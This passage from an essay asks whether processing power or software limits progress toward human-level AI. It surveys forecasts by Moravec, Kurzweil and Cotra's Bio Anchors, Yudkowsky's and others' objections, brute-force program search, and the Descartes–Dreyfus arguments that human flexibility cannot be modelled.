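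This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the estimate for the brain had come out a hundred times higher, an efficiency of 1 in 3,000 would have sounded just as reasonable. The check also assumes that Kasparov's level of play takes a fixed amount of computation, but Stockfish beat Rebel 1,000 times on the same computer, so the level of play also depends heavily on the program.

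### Thirty years at one MIPS

An obvious objection in 1998 was that computers had become vastly faster since the 1950s and AI had little to show for it. Moravec replied that AI researchers hadn't been using the faster computers. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful. But funding for AI shrank and the number of research groups grew, so the groups moved from machines costing millions of dollars to minicomputers and then to $10,000 workstations. All of these ran at roughly 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect. Researchers' machines sped up only after 1990, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and in those years programs became able to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across the country.

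He also reported that robot vision programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a complicated grey patch at 10 MIPS, and a road at 100 MIPS. Chess offered a rough comparison with the rest of AI, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs kept improving through the decades when the rest of AI was stuck. Moravec attributed this to a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful tuning, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

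All this is decent evidence that slow hardware can hold AI back, but much weaker evidence that hardware was the only thing missing. As Moravec noted, chess attracted talented programmers as well as fast computers. Chess also has exact rules and a clear winner, so a chess program can use raw speed in a way that a program for running a household can't.

Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of a human brain's processing power. Because people were plentiful, he didn't expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one. He expected humanlike machines once the hardware cost about $1,000, which he thought would happen in the 2020s.

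Grace (2015) pointed out that $1,000 was a strangely low threshold. A machine that could replace a worker earning $50 an hour would be worth about a million dollars over three years, so somebody should build one long before the price fell to $1,000. She calculated that, by Moravec's estimate, computing power equal to a brain's already cost only about $3 an hour in 2015. If his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have started. It hadn't, so at least one of those assumptions was probably wrong, but it was unclear which. Other estimates of the computing needed to emulate a brain put the price as high as a trillion dollars an hour, and anyone who preferred those could say that the hardware was still too expensive.

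### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the brain's processing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections per cell and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much processing power around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049.

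These dates depend more on the growth of computing than on the estimate for the brain. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, and found that the doubling time had fallen from three years to one. He knew that engineers couldn't keep shrinking transistors forever, but he regarded the silicon chip as the fifth in a series of technologies, each of which had taken over when the one before reached its limit, and he expected a sixth. If speed doubles every year, an estimate of the brain that is a thousand times too low makes the forecast only about ten years too early. A slowdown in the doubling would affect the forecast much more.

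In an interview about his 2024 book, Kurzweil told Science Friday that the latest hardware did 135 billion calculations a second per dollar. That is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second for $1,000, less than a hundredth of what he had forecast for 2023. The two numbers may not be comparable, because in 2001 he assumed the use of circuits specialized for neural networks, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper per calculation. He still expected machines to match people in 2029.

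Kurzweil's best-known forecast, a "singularity" in 2045, also comes from adding up hardware. According to the reconstruction of his argument in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the mid-2040s people will be producing a billion times more computing capacity each year than all living human brains have. He concedes that hardware isn't enough without the right software, which he expects scientists to get mainly by scanning brains and copying their design.

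### The bitter lesson

A different answer to the software problem is that people don't need to work out the program themselves. Richard Sutton is a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that the main lesson of AI's history is that general methods that can use ever more computation are the most successful in the long run.

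Sutton describes a pattern that he thinks has repeated across AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, and this works at first. After a while the program stops improving, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. Meanwhile computation becomes cheap, and somebody overtakes the program with a simpler method that can use far more of it. The researchers are usually disappointed, which is why he calls the lesson bitter.

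In chess, many researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search. Twenty years later, Go programs also succeeded through search, and they learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that did much more computation won. In computer vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes for neural networks that learn from examples. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

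The history isn't quite this simple. Deep Blue searched on an enormous scale, but Moravec reports that it also had a large database of openings and endings, and that its builders tuned its scoring of positions with help from grandmasters. Sutton himself mentions that modern vision networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter at every point of an image.

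Even if Sutton is right about every case, he is comparing methods, and the winning methods were also software that somebody had to invent. A computer a million times faster would not have helped a 1970s speech program that couldn't use the extra speed. So the essay supports a weaker claim than Moravec's: once people have a method that improves with computation, more hardware can do much of the work they used to do by hand. Accepting even this claim would be a big concession for anyone who thinks that people must understand intelligence before they can build it.

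### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned this idea into a forecast in her *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually called Bio Anchors. The report was about "transformative AI", which Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes as AI powerful enough to cause a qualitatively different future, for example by automating essentially all the work that advances science. Cotra warned when she released the report that its numbers were still very much in flux.

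She started from the idea that training turns computation and data into a program. A neural network tries a task over and over, and the training procedure adjusts it slightly after each try. If this can work for any task that people do, we can ask when somebody will be able to afford the computation to train a program with human-level intelligence, instead of when somebody will discover one. Affordability is much easier to study, because people keep records of what computation costs.

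The cost of training a network is roughly

training compute = FLOP/s to run the network × seconds per try × number of tries

If a network can learn everything it needs from tries that last a second, such as choosing the next word of an essay, training costs nearly 100,000 times less than if each try lasts a day. Karnofsky explains that many long tasks can be broken into short ones, since a network that is good at adding the next sentence can write a whole essay one sentence at a time. It is less obvious whether scientific research can be broken up this way. According to Karnofsky, the report's technical reviewers found its treatment of this question the most contentious part.

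Nobody knew how much training would be enough, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and averaged over them:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that one brain performs while its owner grows up.
- The evolution anchor is the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals over the whole of evolutionary history. Most of it comes from nematodes, tiny worms that exist in enormous numbers.
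- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- The neural network anchors assume a network about ten times the size of a human brain, trained in the way people train networks now, with tries that last anything from seconds to years. The factor of ten allows for the possibility that artificial networks are less efficient than brains.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's processing power is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, so

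10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The lifetime anchor, taken literally, implied that ten times as much would be enough. Cotra gave it little weight because artificial networks need far more examples than a child does, and because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the structure a newborn's brain already has. The neural network anchors influenced the result most. According to Karnofsky, training a network of the required size on the hardest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world.

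Cotra then projected three trends: how much companies would spend on training, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how much less computation better algorithms would need for the same result. The product of these is "effective compute", and transformative AI becomes likely when it reaches the amount required. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. (Karnofsky gives slightly later years for the first two.)

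Karnofsky acknowledges that the forecast could be too optimistic because it treats computing power as the bottleneck. Developers also need researchers, experiments and a way to give a network a huge number of tries at the task, which may be very hard to arrange if the task is making a scientific discovery. A commenter on Cotra's post argued that her model doesn't assume computing is the bottleneck, because anyone who thinks data is scarcer can enter a much higher computing requirement and a slower rate of improvement. This is true, but the answer then depends mostly on numbers that can't be estimated from the price of computers.

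### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thought the entire approach was a mistake. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes his case mostly in an imaginary conversation set in 1988 between himself and Moravec, who has just predicted human-level AI for about 2010. (The real Moravec had forecast in a book of that year that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010. They got there early: Japan's Earth Simulator ran at about 35 trillion in 2002.)

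Yudkowsky says the arrival date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how fast people learn about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power it takes to build a mind given what people know at the time. Moravec had a good graph of the first. The second is much harder to measure, and Yudkowsky thinks people know almost nothing about the third. He compares this to a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict the end of the world without knowing the current minimum.

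The brain's processing power is supposed to indicate how much computation human-level intelligence needs. Yudkowsky replies that brains and computers compute too differently for one to indicate how much the other needs. A typical nerve cell fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can do only a short sequence of steps in the time it takes to recognize a face, and it compensates by doing an enormous number of steps at once. A computer chip can do billions of steps one after another. A machine that does 1,000 steps in sequence can imitate one that does 1,000 steps side by side, but the reverse isn't generally true, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. Some tasks that take a brain a great deal of computation might therefore take a computer very little.

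He also parodies the argument by applying it to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that human-level AI would arrive when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy differently, so matching the wattage is meaningless, and he thinks matching the number of operations is equally meaningless.

The parody is a little unfair, because computation is much closer than electricity to what a brain contributes to intelligence. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with the claim that human-level processing power is enough *to run* a human-level mind, since he is confident that a builder who really understood intelligence could make do with fewer operations than a brain uses. But it counts against using the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive. How much computation builders need depends on how well they understand intelligence,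 so the brain's figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum for them. Cotra's projection of better algorithms was meant to allow for growing knowledge, but this was the trend she had studied least.

### How the forecast fared

It was also the trend that she got most wrong. Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's 2025 comparison of data from the research group Epoch AI with the assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who had updated her model. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, this is the difference between a 600-fold and a 140,000-fold increase.

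Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs but assumed slower progress than the study found. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

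Alexander thinks Cotra's method performed rather well. The trends were about as smooth as she had hoped, and correcting one number would have brought her forecast close to current expectations. He also thinks the strange anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. But he is judging the forecast's inputs, since its original date of around 2050 hasn't arrived yet. He calls that date implausible because most current forecasts are earlier.

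A critic replying to Alexander rejects both defences. The critic argues that if an economist's forecast gave weight to both the end of the world and the arrival of generous aliens, nobody would trust the rest of it just because those two possibilities balanced. Rough estimates work when each step is off by a small factor, and the critic thinks that counting the computations of nematodes was a sign that Cotra's steps no longer had much to do with the subject. The critic considers Yudkowsky the clear winner of the dispute because he expected AI earlier than Cotra did.

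The critic and Alexander also disagree about why AI improved so quickly. Since 2024 developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, which uses more computation for each question. The critic says that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before, and that the new technique made up much of the difference. On this account, the technique is the kind of discovery that Yudkowsky had said would upset the forecast. Alexander sees it as a bend in the trend, too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. The technique fits Sutton's lesson quite well, since the new method people had to find was another way to turn computation into results.

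Cotra's error was mostly about software, but hardware contributed slightly more than half of the measured growth. That growth, 10.7 times a year, was the product of 3.6 times as much computation and algorithms that were 3 times as efficient. Because these factors multiply, the natural way to compare them is on a logarithmic scale, which gives hardware the slightly larger share. AI would have progressed far more slowly without the extra computation or without the better algorithms. The two are also hard to separate, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take computation. So Moravec was right that hardware can determine the pace of progress, but a forecaster who knew only the hardware trend would have missed nearly half of the growth.

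The lifetime anchor gives a more direct test of whether a human amount of computation brings human intelligence with it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about twenty times as much as a brain performs in 32 years on Carlsmith's estimate. It knew more facts than any person but couldn't do many jobs that an ordinary adult can learn in a few weeks. If the brain performs more computation than Carlsmith estimates, GPT-4 may not have had enough. If it did have enough, people get much more out of their computation than GPT-4 did, whether because they learn in a better way or because they inherit abilities that evolved before they were born.

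## The case that the program is the hard part

If GPT-4 had as much computation behind it as a person has and still fell short of human-level intelligence, its program was probably the reason. The view that the program would be harder to get than the hardware is older than the field of AI. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought that building a machine to do well at this was "mainly" a problem of programming.

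### Turing's sixty programmers

Estimates of the brain's storage capacity in Turing's day ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the lower ones and believed that only a very small fraction of the capacity was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He would have been surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits, or half the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by his figures, at least against a blind judge. Engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ bits. He also doubted that machines needed to get any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells.

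That left the question of what to put in the store. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". If his digits were binary, this comes to almost exactly the storage he had allowed:

60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 bits a day ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ bits

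Turing was too optimistic about speed. A brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells working at once, while the Manchester computer he used did roughly a thousand operations a second. Even Moravec's low estimate of the brain's speed is about 100 billion times that. Turing's storage figure is harder to judge. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, for the human 56% of the time. The model's 405 billion adjustable numbers fill about 6,000 times the storage Turing expected, but a much smaller program might do as well.

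The claim that hardware is plentiful has since become much more plausible. In 2017 AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that computers could already match a brain's processing power for no more than the cost of employing a person. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, which is Carlsmith's estimate for the brain.

### The complexity brake

In a 1999 letter to The New York Review of Books answering Searle's review of his book, Kurzweil called adequate computing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of intelligence. He wrote that his main thesis was about reverse engineering the brain. Searle replied that the book contained almost nothing about how the brain works.

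So when the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems", he wasn't contradicting anything Kurzweil had said in that letter. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh quotes Pinker's remark and adds, adapting an example from the writer Vernor Vinge, that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh nevertheless expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. These writers disagree about how long the software will take.

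Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the singularity would come later than 2045, the date Kurzweil had predicted. They thought that research on the mind runs into a "complexity brake", meaning that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to go further and the more complicated their theories become. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), Allen argued that getting the software requires people to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. He thought all three were unlikely by 2045 because neither brain science nor AI research seemed to be accelerating. AI Impacts points out that he offered only qualitative evidence for this. Without a measure of how fast a field is moving and how far it has to go, calling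 its progress slow doesn't rule out success by a particular date.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that software improves exponentially too. He cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. But people already knew how to solve that problem in 1988 and only needed to do it faster, whereas nobody in 2011 had even a slow program for human-level intelligence.

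Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain looks, because the human genome holds only about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million. The biologist P. Z. Myers had objected to an earlier version of this argument, saying that the genome specifies proteins, not the brain itself, which emerges from their interactions as an embryo develops. Kurzweil answered that he was using the genome only to estimate how complicated the design could be, and wanted to learn the design itself from brains. But even a design with a short description can be very hard to find.

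### Why brute search does not close the gap

Perhaps a computer could find the program by trying everything. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to do this that requires no insight into the problem, as long as the computer can check whether a proposed solution is right. The computer runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program of *n* bits 1/2ⁿ of the total time, so shorter programs get more. (The programs have to be in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole.) Since there are infinitely many programs, the computer works in rounds, doubling the total time and adding longer programs each round. It checks every answer and stops at the first correct one.

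If the right program gets 1/2ⁿ of the time, the search takes about 2ⁿ times as long as that program would take alone:

search time ≈ 2ⁿ × running time of the right program

Theorists consider this optimal because the factor stays the same however large the problem becomes. In practice the factor is far too large. For a program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Suppose, unrealistically, that the right program needs just one operation and that checking it takes no time. A supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would still take about 40,000 years to find it, and a machine with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ would take 40 million. If the program had to run for one second at a brain's speed before anyone could tell that it was intelligent, the supercomputer would take about three billion times the age of the universe.

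A 1,000-bit program is only a line or two of ordinary code, but Levin's factor for it is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. If every atom in the observable universe had been a supercomputer since the Big Bang, together they would have done roughly 10¹¹⁶ operations. Better hardware barely helps, because a computer a thousand times faster can only search for programs ten bits longer in the same time. A later algorithm cuts the factor to about five, but it first has to search through proofs. That search takes the same time whatever the input, and the time again grows exponentially with the length of the proofs.

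Levin's search also needs a way to test each candidate program, and there is no quick test for intelligence. Turing's game takes a human judge several minutes per candidate, and there would be more than 10³⁰ candidates. A builder could shorten the program the search has to find by supplying useful ready-made parts, but choosing those parts requires knowing something about how intelligence works.

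Unlimited processing power and a reliable test would be enough to produce human-level intelligence, provided that a program for it exists, but human-level processing power is far too little for this approach.

### Copying a brain or rerunning evolution

Copying a brain would avoid the search, because the design already exists. Whoever copied it wouldn't have to understand how the whole brain produces intelligence, but would have to know how its parts behave. Allen and Greaves compared this with simulating a bird's flight, for which a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy isn't enough because it doesn't show how the parts function together.

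Evolution, the other method known to have produced human intelligence, had feedback on partial progress. Imagine a lock with 100 switches. If the lock gives no sign until every switch is right, opening it could take 2¹⁰⁰ tries. If it shows how many switches are right, a burglar can flip them one at a time, keep each flip that raises the count, and get in after about 100 tries. Natural selection is more like the second case, because an animal with slightly better eyes may leave more offspring long before any animal has a good eye.

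Evolution therefore needs vastly less computation than Levin's search, but still a very large amount. The evolution anchor in Bio Anchors is 10⁴¹ FLOP. In their draft *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked this figure against the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. They assumed that living things turn energy into computation as efficiently as a human body does, which they consider generous, and got an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. A supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take over 600 trillion years to do that much. The figure also leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in, a problem that Ahuja and Schmidt found hard to make progress on. With the same amount of computation, Levin's search couldn't get past programs of about 134 bits, or 17 characters.

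People might produce intelligence with much less computation than rerunning evolution would take. Turing pointed out that an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness doesn't have to wait for a random mutation to fix it. But the estimate for rerunning evolution isn't a safe maximum, because evolution may have been lucky, and anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it succeeded. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this selection effect in 2012. If intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion trillion, a single full rerun of evolution would almost certainly not produce it.

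Philosophers disagree about how strongly our existence supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Some hold that finding oneself alive makes theories with more observers more probable, which would favour that view. Others reject this inference, which would leave our existence as very weak evidence either way.

Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that this selection effect distorts less. Octopuses and crows are good at solving problems, and their ancestors separated from ours long before any of them had a large brain. People could have evolved to ask the question even if octopuses had never become intelligent, so the octopus's abilities suggest that some of the steps towards intelligence are fairly easy once animals have nervous systems. These abilities aren't evidence about how easy the earlier steps were, which octopuses and people share, or the last ones, which only our lineage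 took.

### A simple program not yet found

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the brain owes much of its ability to a fairly simple learning algorithm that researchers haven't discovered. He estimated in 2023 that once they have it, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would probably be enough to run a human-level AI, a speed that a single graphics chip can reach. This is the modern version of Turing's position, in which people already have the hardware at home and lack only the program.

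If Byrnes is right, learning wouldn't need a data centre either. By the lifetime anchor's arithmetic, 32 years of learning at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to 10²³ FLOP, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. His view gets some support from how few words children need to learn language. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion pieces of words. Some of the child's advantage may be inherited, though, and a child also learns from seeing and touching things.

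The weakness of the estimate is that it gives the computing power needed to run an algorithm nobody has seen. Byrnes can argue from what the brain's parts seem to do, but if the algorithm depends on more of the brain's detail than he expects, it will need more hardware. Nobody can say how long the discovery will take, either. It could come next year, or the complexity brake could delay it for decades.

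### Programs nobody wrote

Training is the strongest reply to this case, because it has produced programs that nobody knew how to write. Turing saw this possibility when he worked out how long his sixty programmers would take. He remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain would be like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The builder would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

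Turing also noticed that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore proposed also giving the machine instructions in a language.

Language models get around the problem differently. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next piece of a word in an enormous amount of text, so every piece supplied a correction. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure calculated whether slightly raising or lowering each adjustable number in the network would have improved the predictions, then adjusted all the numbers at once.

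The savings are enormous. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up almost three trillion bits at 16 bits each. Training found workable values for all of them with about 10²³ FLOP. Levin's search with that budget would get no further than programs of about 76 bits, even at one operation per candidate. (The comparison flatters training a little, since a great many different settings would have worked about equally well.)

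Allen and Greaves assumed that people would need a detailed understanding of intelligence to write intelligent software. Training weakens this assumption a good deal, because GPT-3's developers built it without being able to explain how it wrote a paragraph. Turing had predicted that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it.

People still have to write the program that does the training, though it can be short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published one that reproduces GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, in about 600 lines, although it relies on large libraries of existing code. Six hundred lines are roughly 200,000 bits, far too many for a blind search. Researchers found the design through decades of ideas and experiments, many of which needed fast computers. So the program was hard to find, but much easier to find than Turing's billion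 digits would be, and more processing power helped with the search.

People already disagreed in 2022 about how far such programs could go. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) describes an email exchange about whether ever larger successors to GPT-3 would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Pinker was more struck by GPT-3's blunders, and Aaronson by its abilities. A sceptic like Pinker can accept that training finds programs and still doubt that it will find one for human-level intelligence.

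One reason to doubt that processing power is enough is that training also needs a way to tell better attempts from worse ones. Text supplies the actual next word to compare with each prediction, and a game of chess has a result. It's much harder to score an attempt at running a company or choosing a research problem, because the results may take years to appear and nobody can replay the situation to see whether another choice would have worked better.

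## The case that human flexibility cannot be modelled

People regularly cope with situations that nobody prepared them for and nobody can recreate. Critics have long argued that no machine will ever match this, however fast it runs and however much it is trained. If they're right, nobody will ever have a program for human-level intelligence.

### Descartes's universal instrument

René Descartes made the argument in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), three centuries before computer programs existed. He thought that animals and the human body were machines, so he wanted a way to tell a person from a machine built to look like one. He proposed two tests, one of conversation and one of action. A machine might cry out that it was hurt when somebody touched it in the right place, but it couldn't arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. It might also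 do some things better than any person, but it would fail at others, which would show that it didn't act from knowledge.

Descartes expected these failures because he thought reason was a "universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action. He considered it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough parts to handle every situation in life. In his time, "morally impossible" meant impossible in practice.

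The clockwork figures of the seventeenth century did need separate parts for separate movements, but computers don't. In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out any procedure that another computing machine can, given a description of it. A program doesn't need a separate line for each situation either. The method of addition taught in school fits on a page and gives the right answer to infinitely many sums. So Descartes's argument still works only if no procedure of manageable length can produce sensible behaviour in all the situations of life.

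In 1950, Turing discussed the claim that human flexibility cannot be modelled, which he called the argument from "informality of behaviour". A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault might make both light up at once. Stopping is probably safest, but it could cause another difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write down what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Critics reasoned that people would be machines if they lived by a definite set of rules, and that since there are no such rules, people aren't machines.

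As Turing pointed out, this is a fallacy. (If it's raining, the street is wet, but the street can be wet without rain.) He also thought the critics were confusing two kinds of rule. A rule of conduct is an instruction that a person can know and follow, such as stopping at a red light. A law of behaviour is a regularity in how someone's body responds, such as squeaking when pinched. Complete laws of behaviour might govern a person who has no complete rules of conduct, and those laws would be enough to make the person a kind of machine.

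Turing thought that failing to find such laws wouldn't prove there were none. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its answer to a new number. So behaviour can follow exact laws and still look lawless. But if people were like Turing's program, a machine couldn't be trained to imitate them by observing what they do.

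### Dreyfus's four assumptions

Dreyfus gave the argument its best-known modern form in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought that AI researchers were optimistic because they took four assumptions for granted:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works through separate on-off operations, like a digital computer.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
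- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can capture whatever people know how to do, so that a computer could use the rules to do it, even if people don't.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense independently of the others.

The argument from processing power doesn't need the first two assumptions, because it doesn't require the brain to be digital or to follow a program. Dreyfus challenged the psychological assumption by observing, in a passage quoted by Built In, that a slide rule doesn't go through the same steps as a digital computer to find a square root, but both find it. The argument from processing power depends instead on the epistemological assumption, that a computer can get the brain's results in its own way.

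Dreyfus accepted that a computer might in principle imitate a person by calculating the physics of the brain. He doubted that this would ever be practical, and cited an estimate by the mathematician Hans Bremermann that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process no more than 10⁹³ bits. That limit would rule out an exact simulation of every particle in a brain, but not a simulation of its nerve cells.

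Dreyfus mainly denied that anyone could write rules for what people know. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer and mathematician, described how people become skilled. A beginner learns to drive with rules such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. An experienced driver changes gear when it feels right and may not be able to say why. The brothers also asked Julio Kaplan, an International Master at chess, to play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is decent evidence that strong players don't consciously reason their way to each move. It doesn't show what Kaplan's nerve cells were doing, and a chess program can beat him whether or not it plays as he does.

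The objection to the ontological assumption is harder to answer, because people understand things in light of their situation. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of a boy who finds his lost toy box in the pen. Readers know this is a playpen, because a toy box won't fit in a pen for writing. A programmer could add a rule about sizes, but the program would then misread a story about a spy who hides a tiny box in a fountain pen. An exception for spies would need exceptions of its own. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they are already involved in a situation, with purposes and a body. For example, sitting on a chair makes sense to creatures that get tired and whose legs bend the right way.

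The Dreyfus brothers updated the case in an essay for *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of Daedalus. They described how AI researchers had moved from general problem-solving methods to programs for "microworlds", such as a table with a few coloured blocks, which they hoped to combine into the real world. By the mid-1970s the researchers were stuck on the problem of common sense. Minsky had hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would cover it. The brothers suspected that there was no theory of common sense to write down. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may simply learn how typical cases behave and how to respond to them.

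### Knowing what to ignore

Researchers who wrote rules for robots had a related problem. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who were using logic to describe the effects of actions, found that they had to state what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. For example, they had to state that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With 100 actions and 10,000 facts, this could take a million extra statements. They called this the frame problem. By the 1990s logicians had workable solutions, which amount to assuming that a fact stays true unless a known action changes it.

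By then philosophers were using the name for the broader problem of how anyone can pick out what matters without first considering everything that doesn't. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but it hasn't worked out that the bomb will come out with the battery. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of an action before acting. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still listing the thousands of irrelevant ones so that it can ignore them.

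The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that nobody can decide beforehand which beliefs to consult, because anything a person believes may turn out to bear on anything else. Even botany can constrain astronomy, as when Fusa Miyake and colleagues reported in 2012 that Japanese cedar rings preserve traces of a burst of radiation that reached the Earth in 774 or 775. A judgement may also depend on a feature that no single belief has, such as the overall simplicity of all one's beliefs. Fodor thought of computation as working on the symbols immediately in front of it, so he couldn't see how it could be sensitive to everything a person believes without an impossibly long search. Even a thousand beliefs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, as many as there are 1,000-bit programs.

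But people don't search all those combinations either, and they often miss what matters. They drive off with a cup of coffee on the roof of the car, which is more or less the first robot's mistake. A machine with human-level intelligence would only have to be about as good as people at guessing what is relevant. The problem for rule-based programs was that nobody knew how to write rules for guessing that well.

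### What carries over to trained networks

Trained networks avoid much of this. No programmer writes rules about traffic lights or playpens for them, and they don't need a list of independent facts. The program still follows exact rules, but these only describe how to combine and adjust numbers. In Turing's terms, a network can have complete laws of behaviour without any rules of conduct. The Dreyfus brothers welcomed this in their Daedalus essay. They thought networks might show that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a theory of the world.

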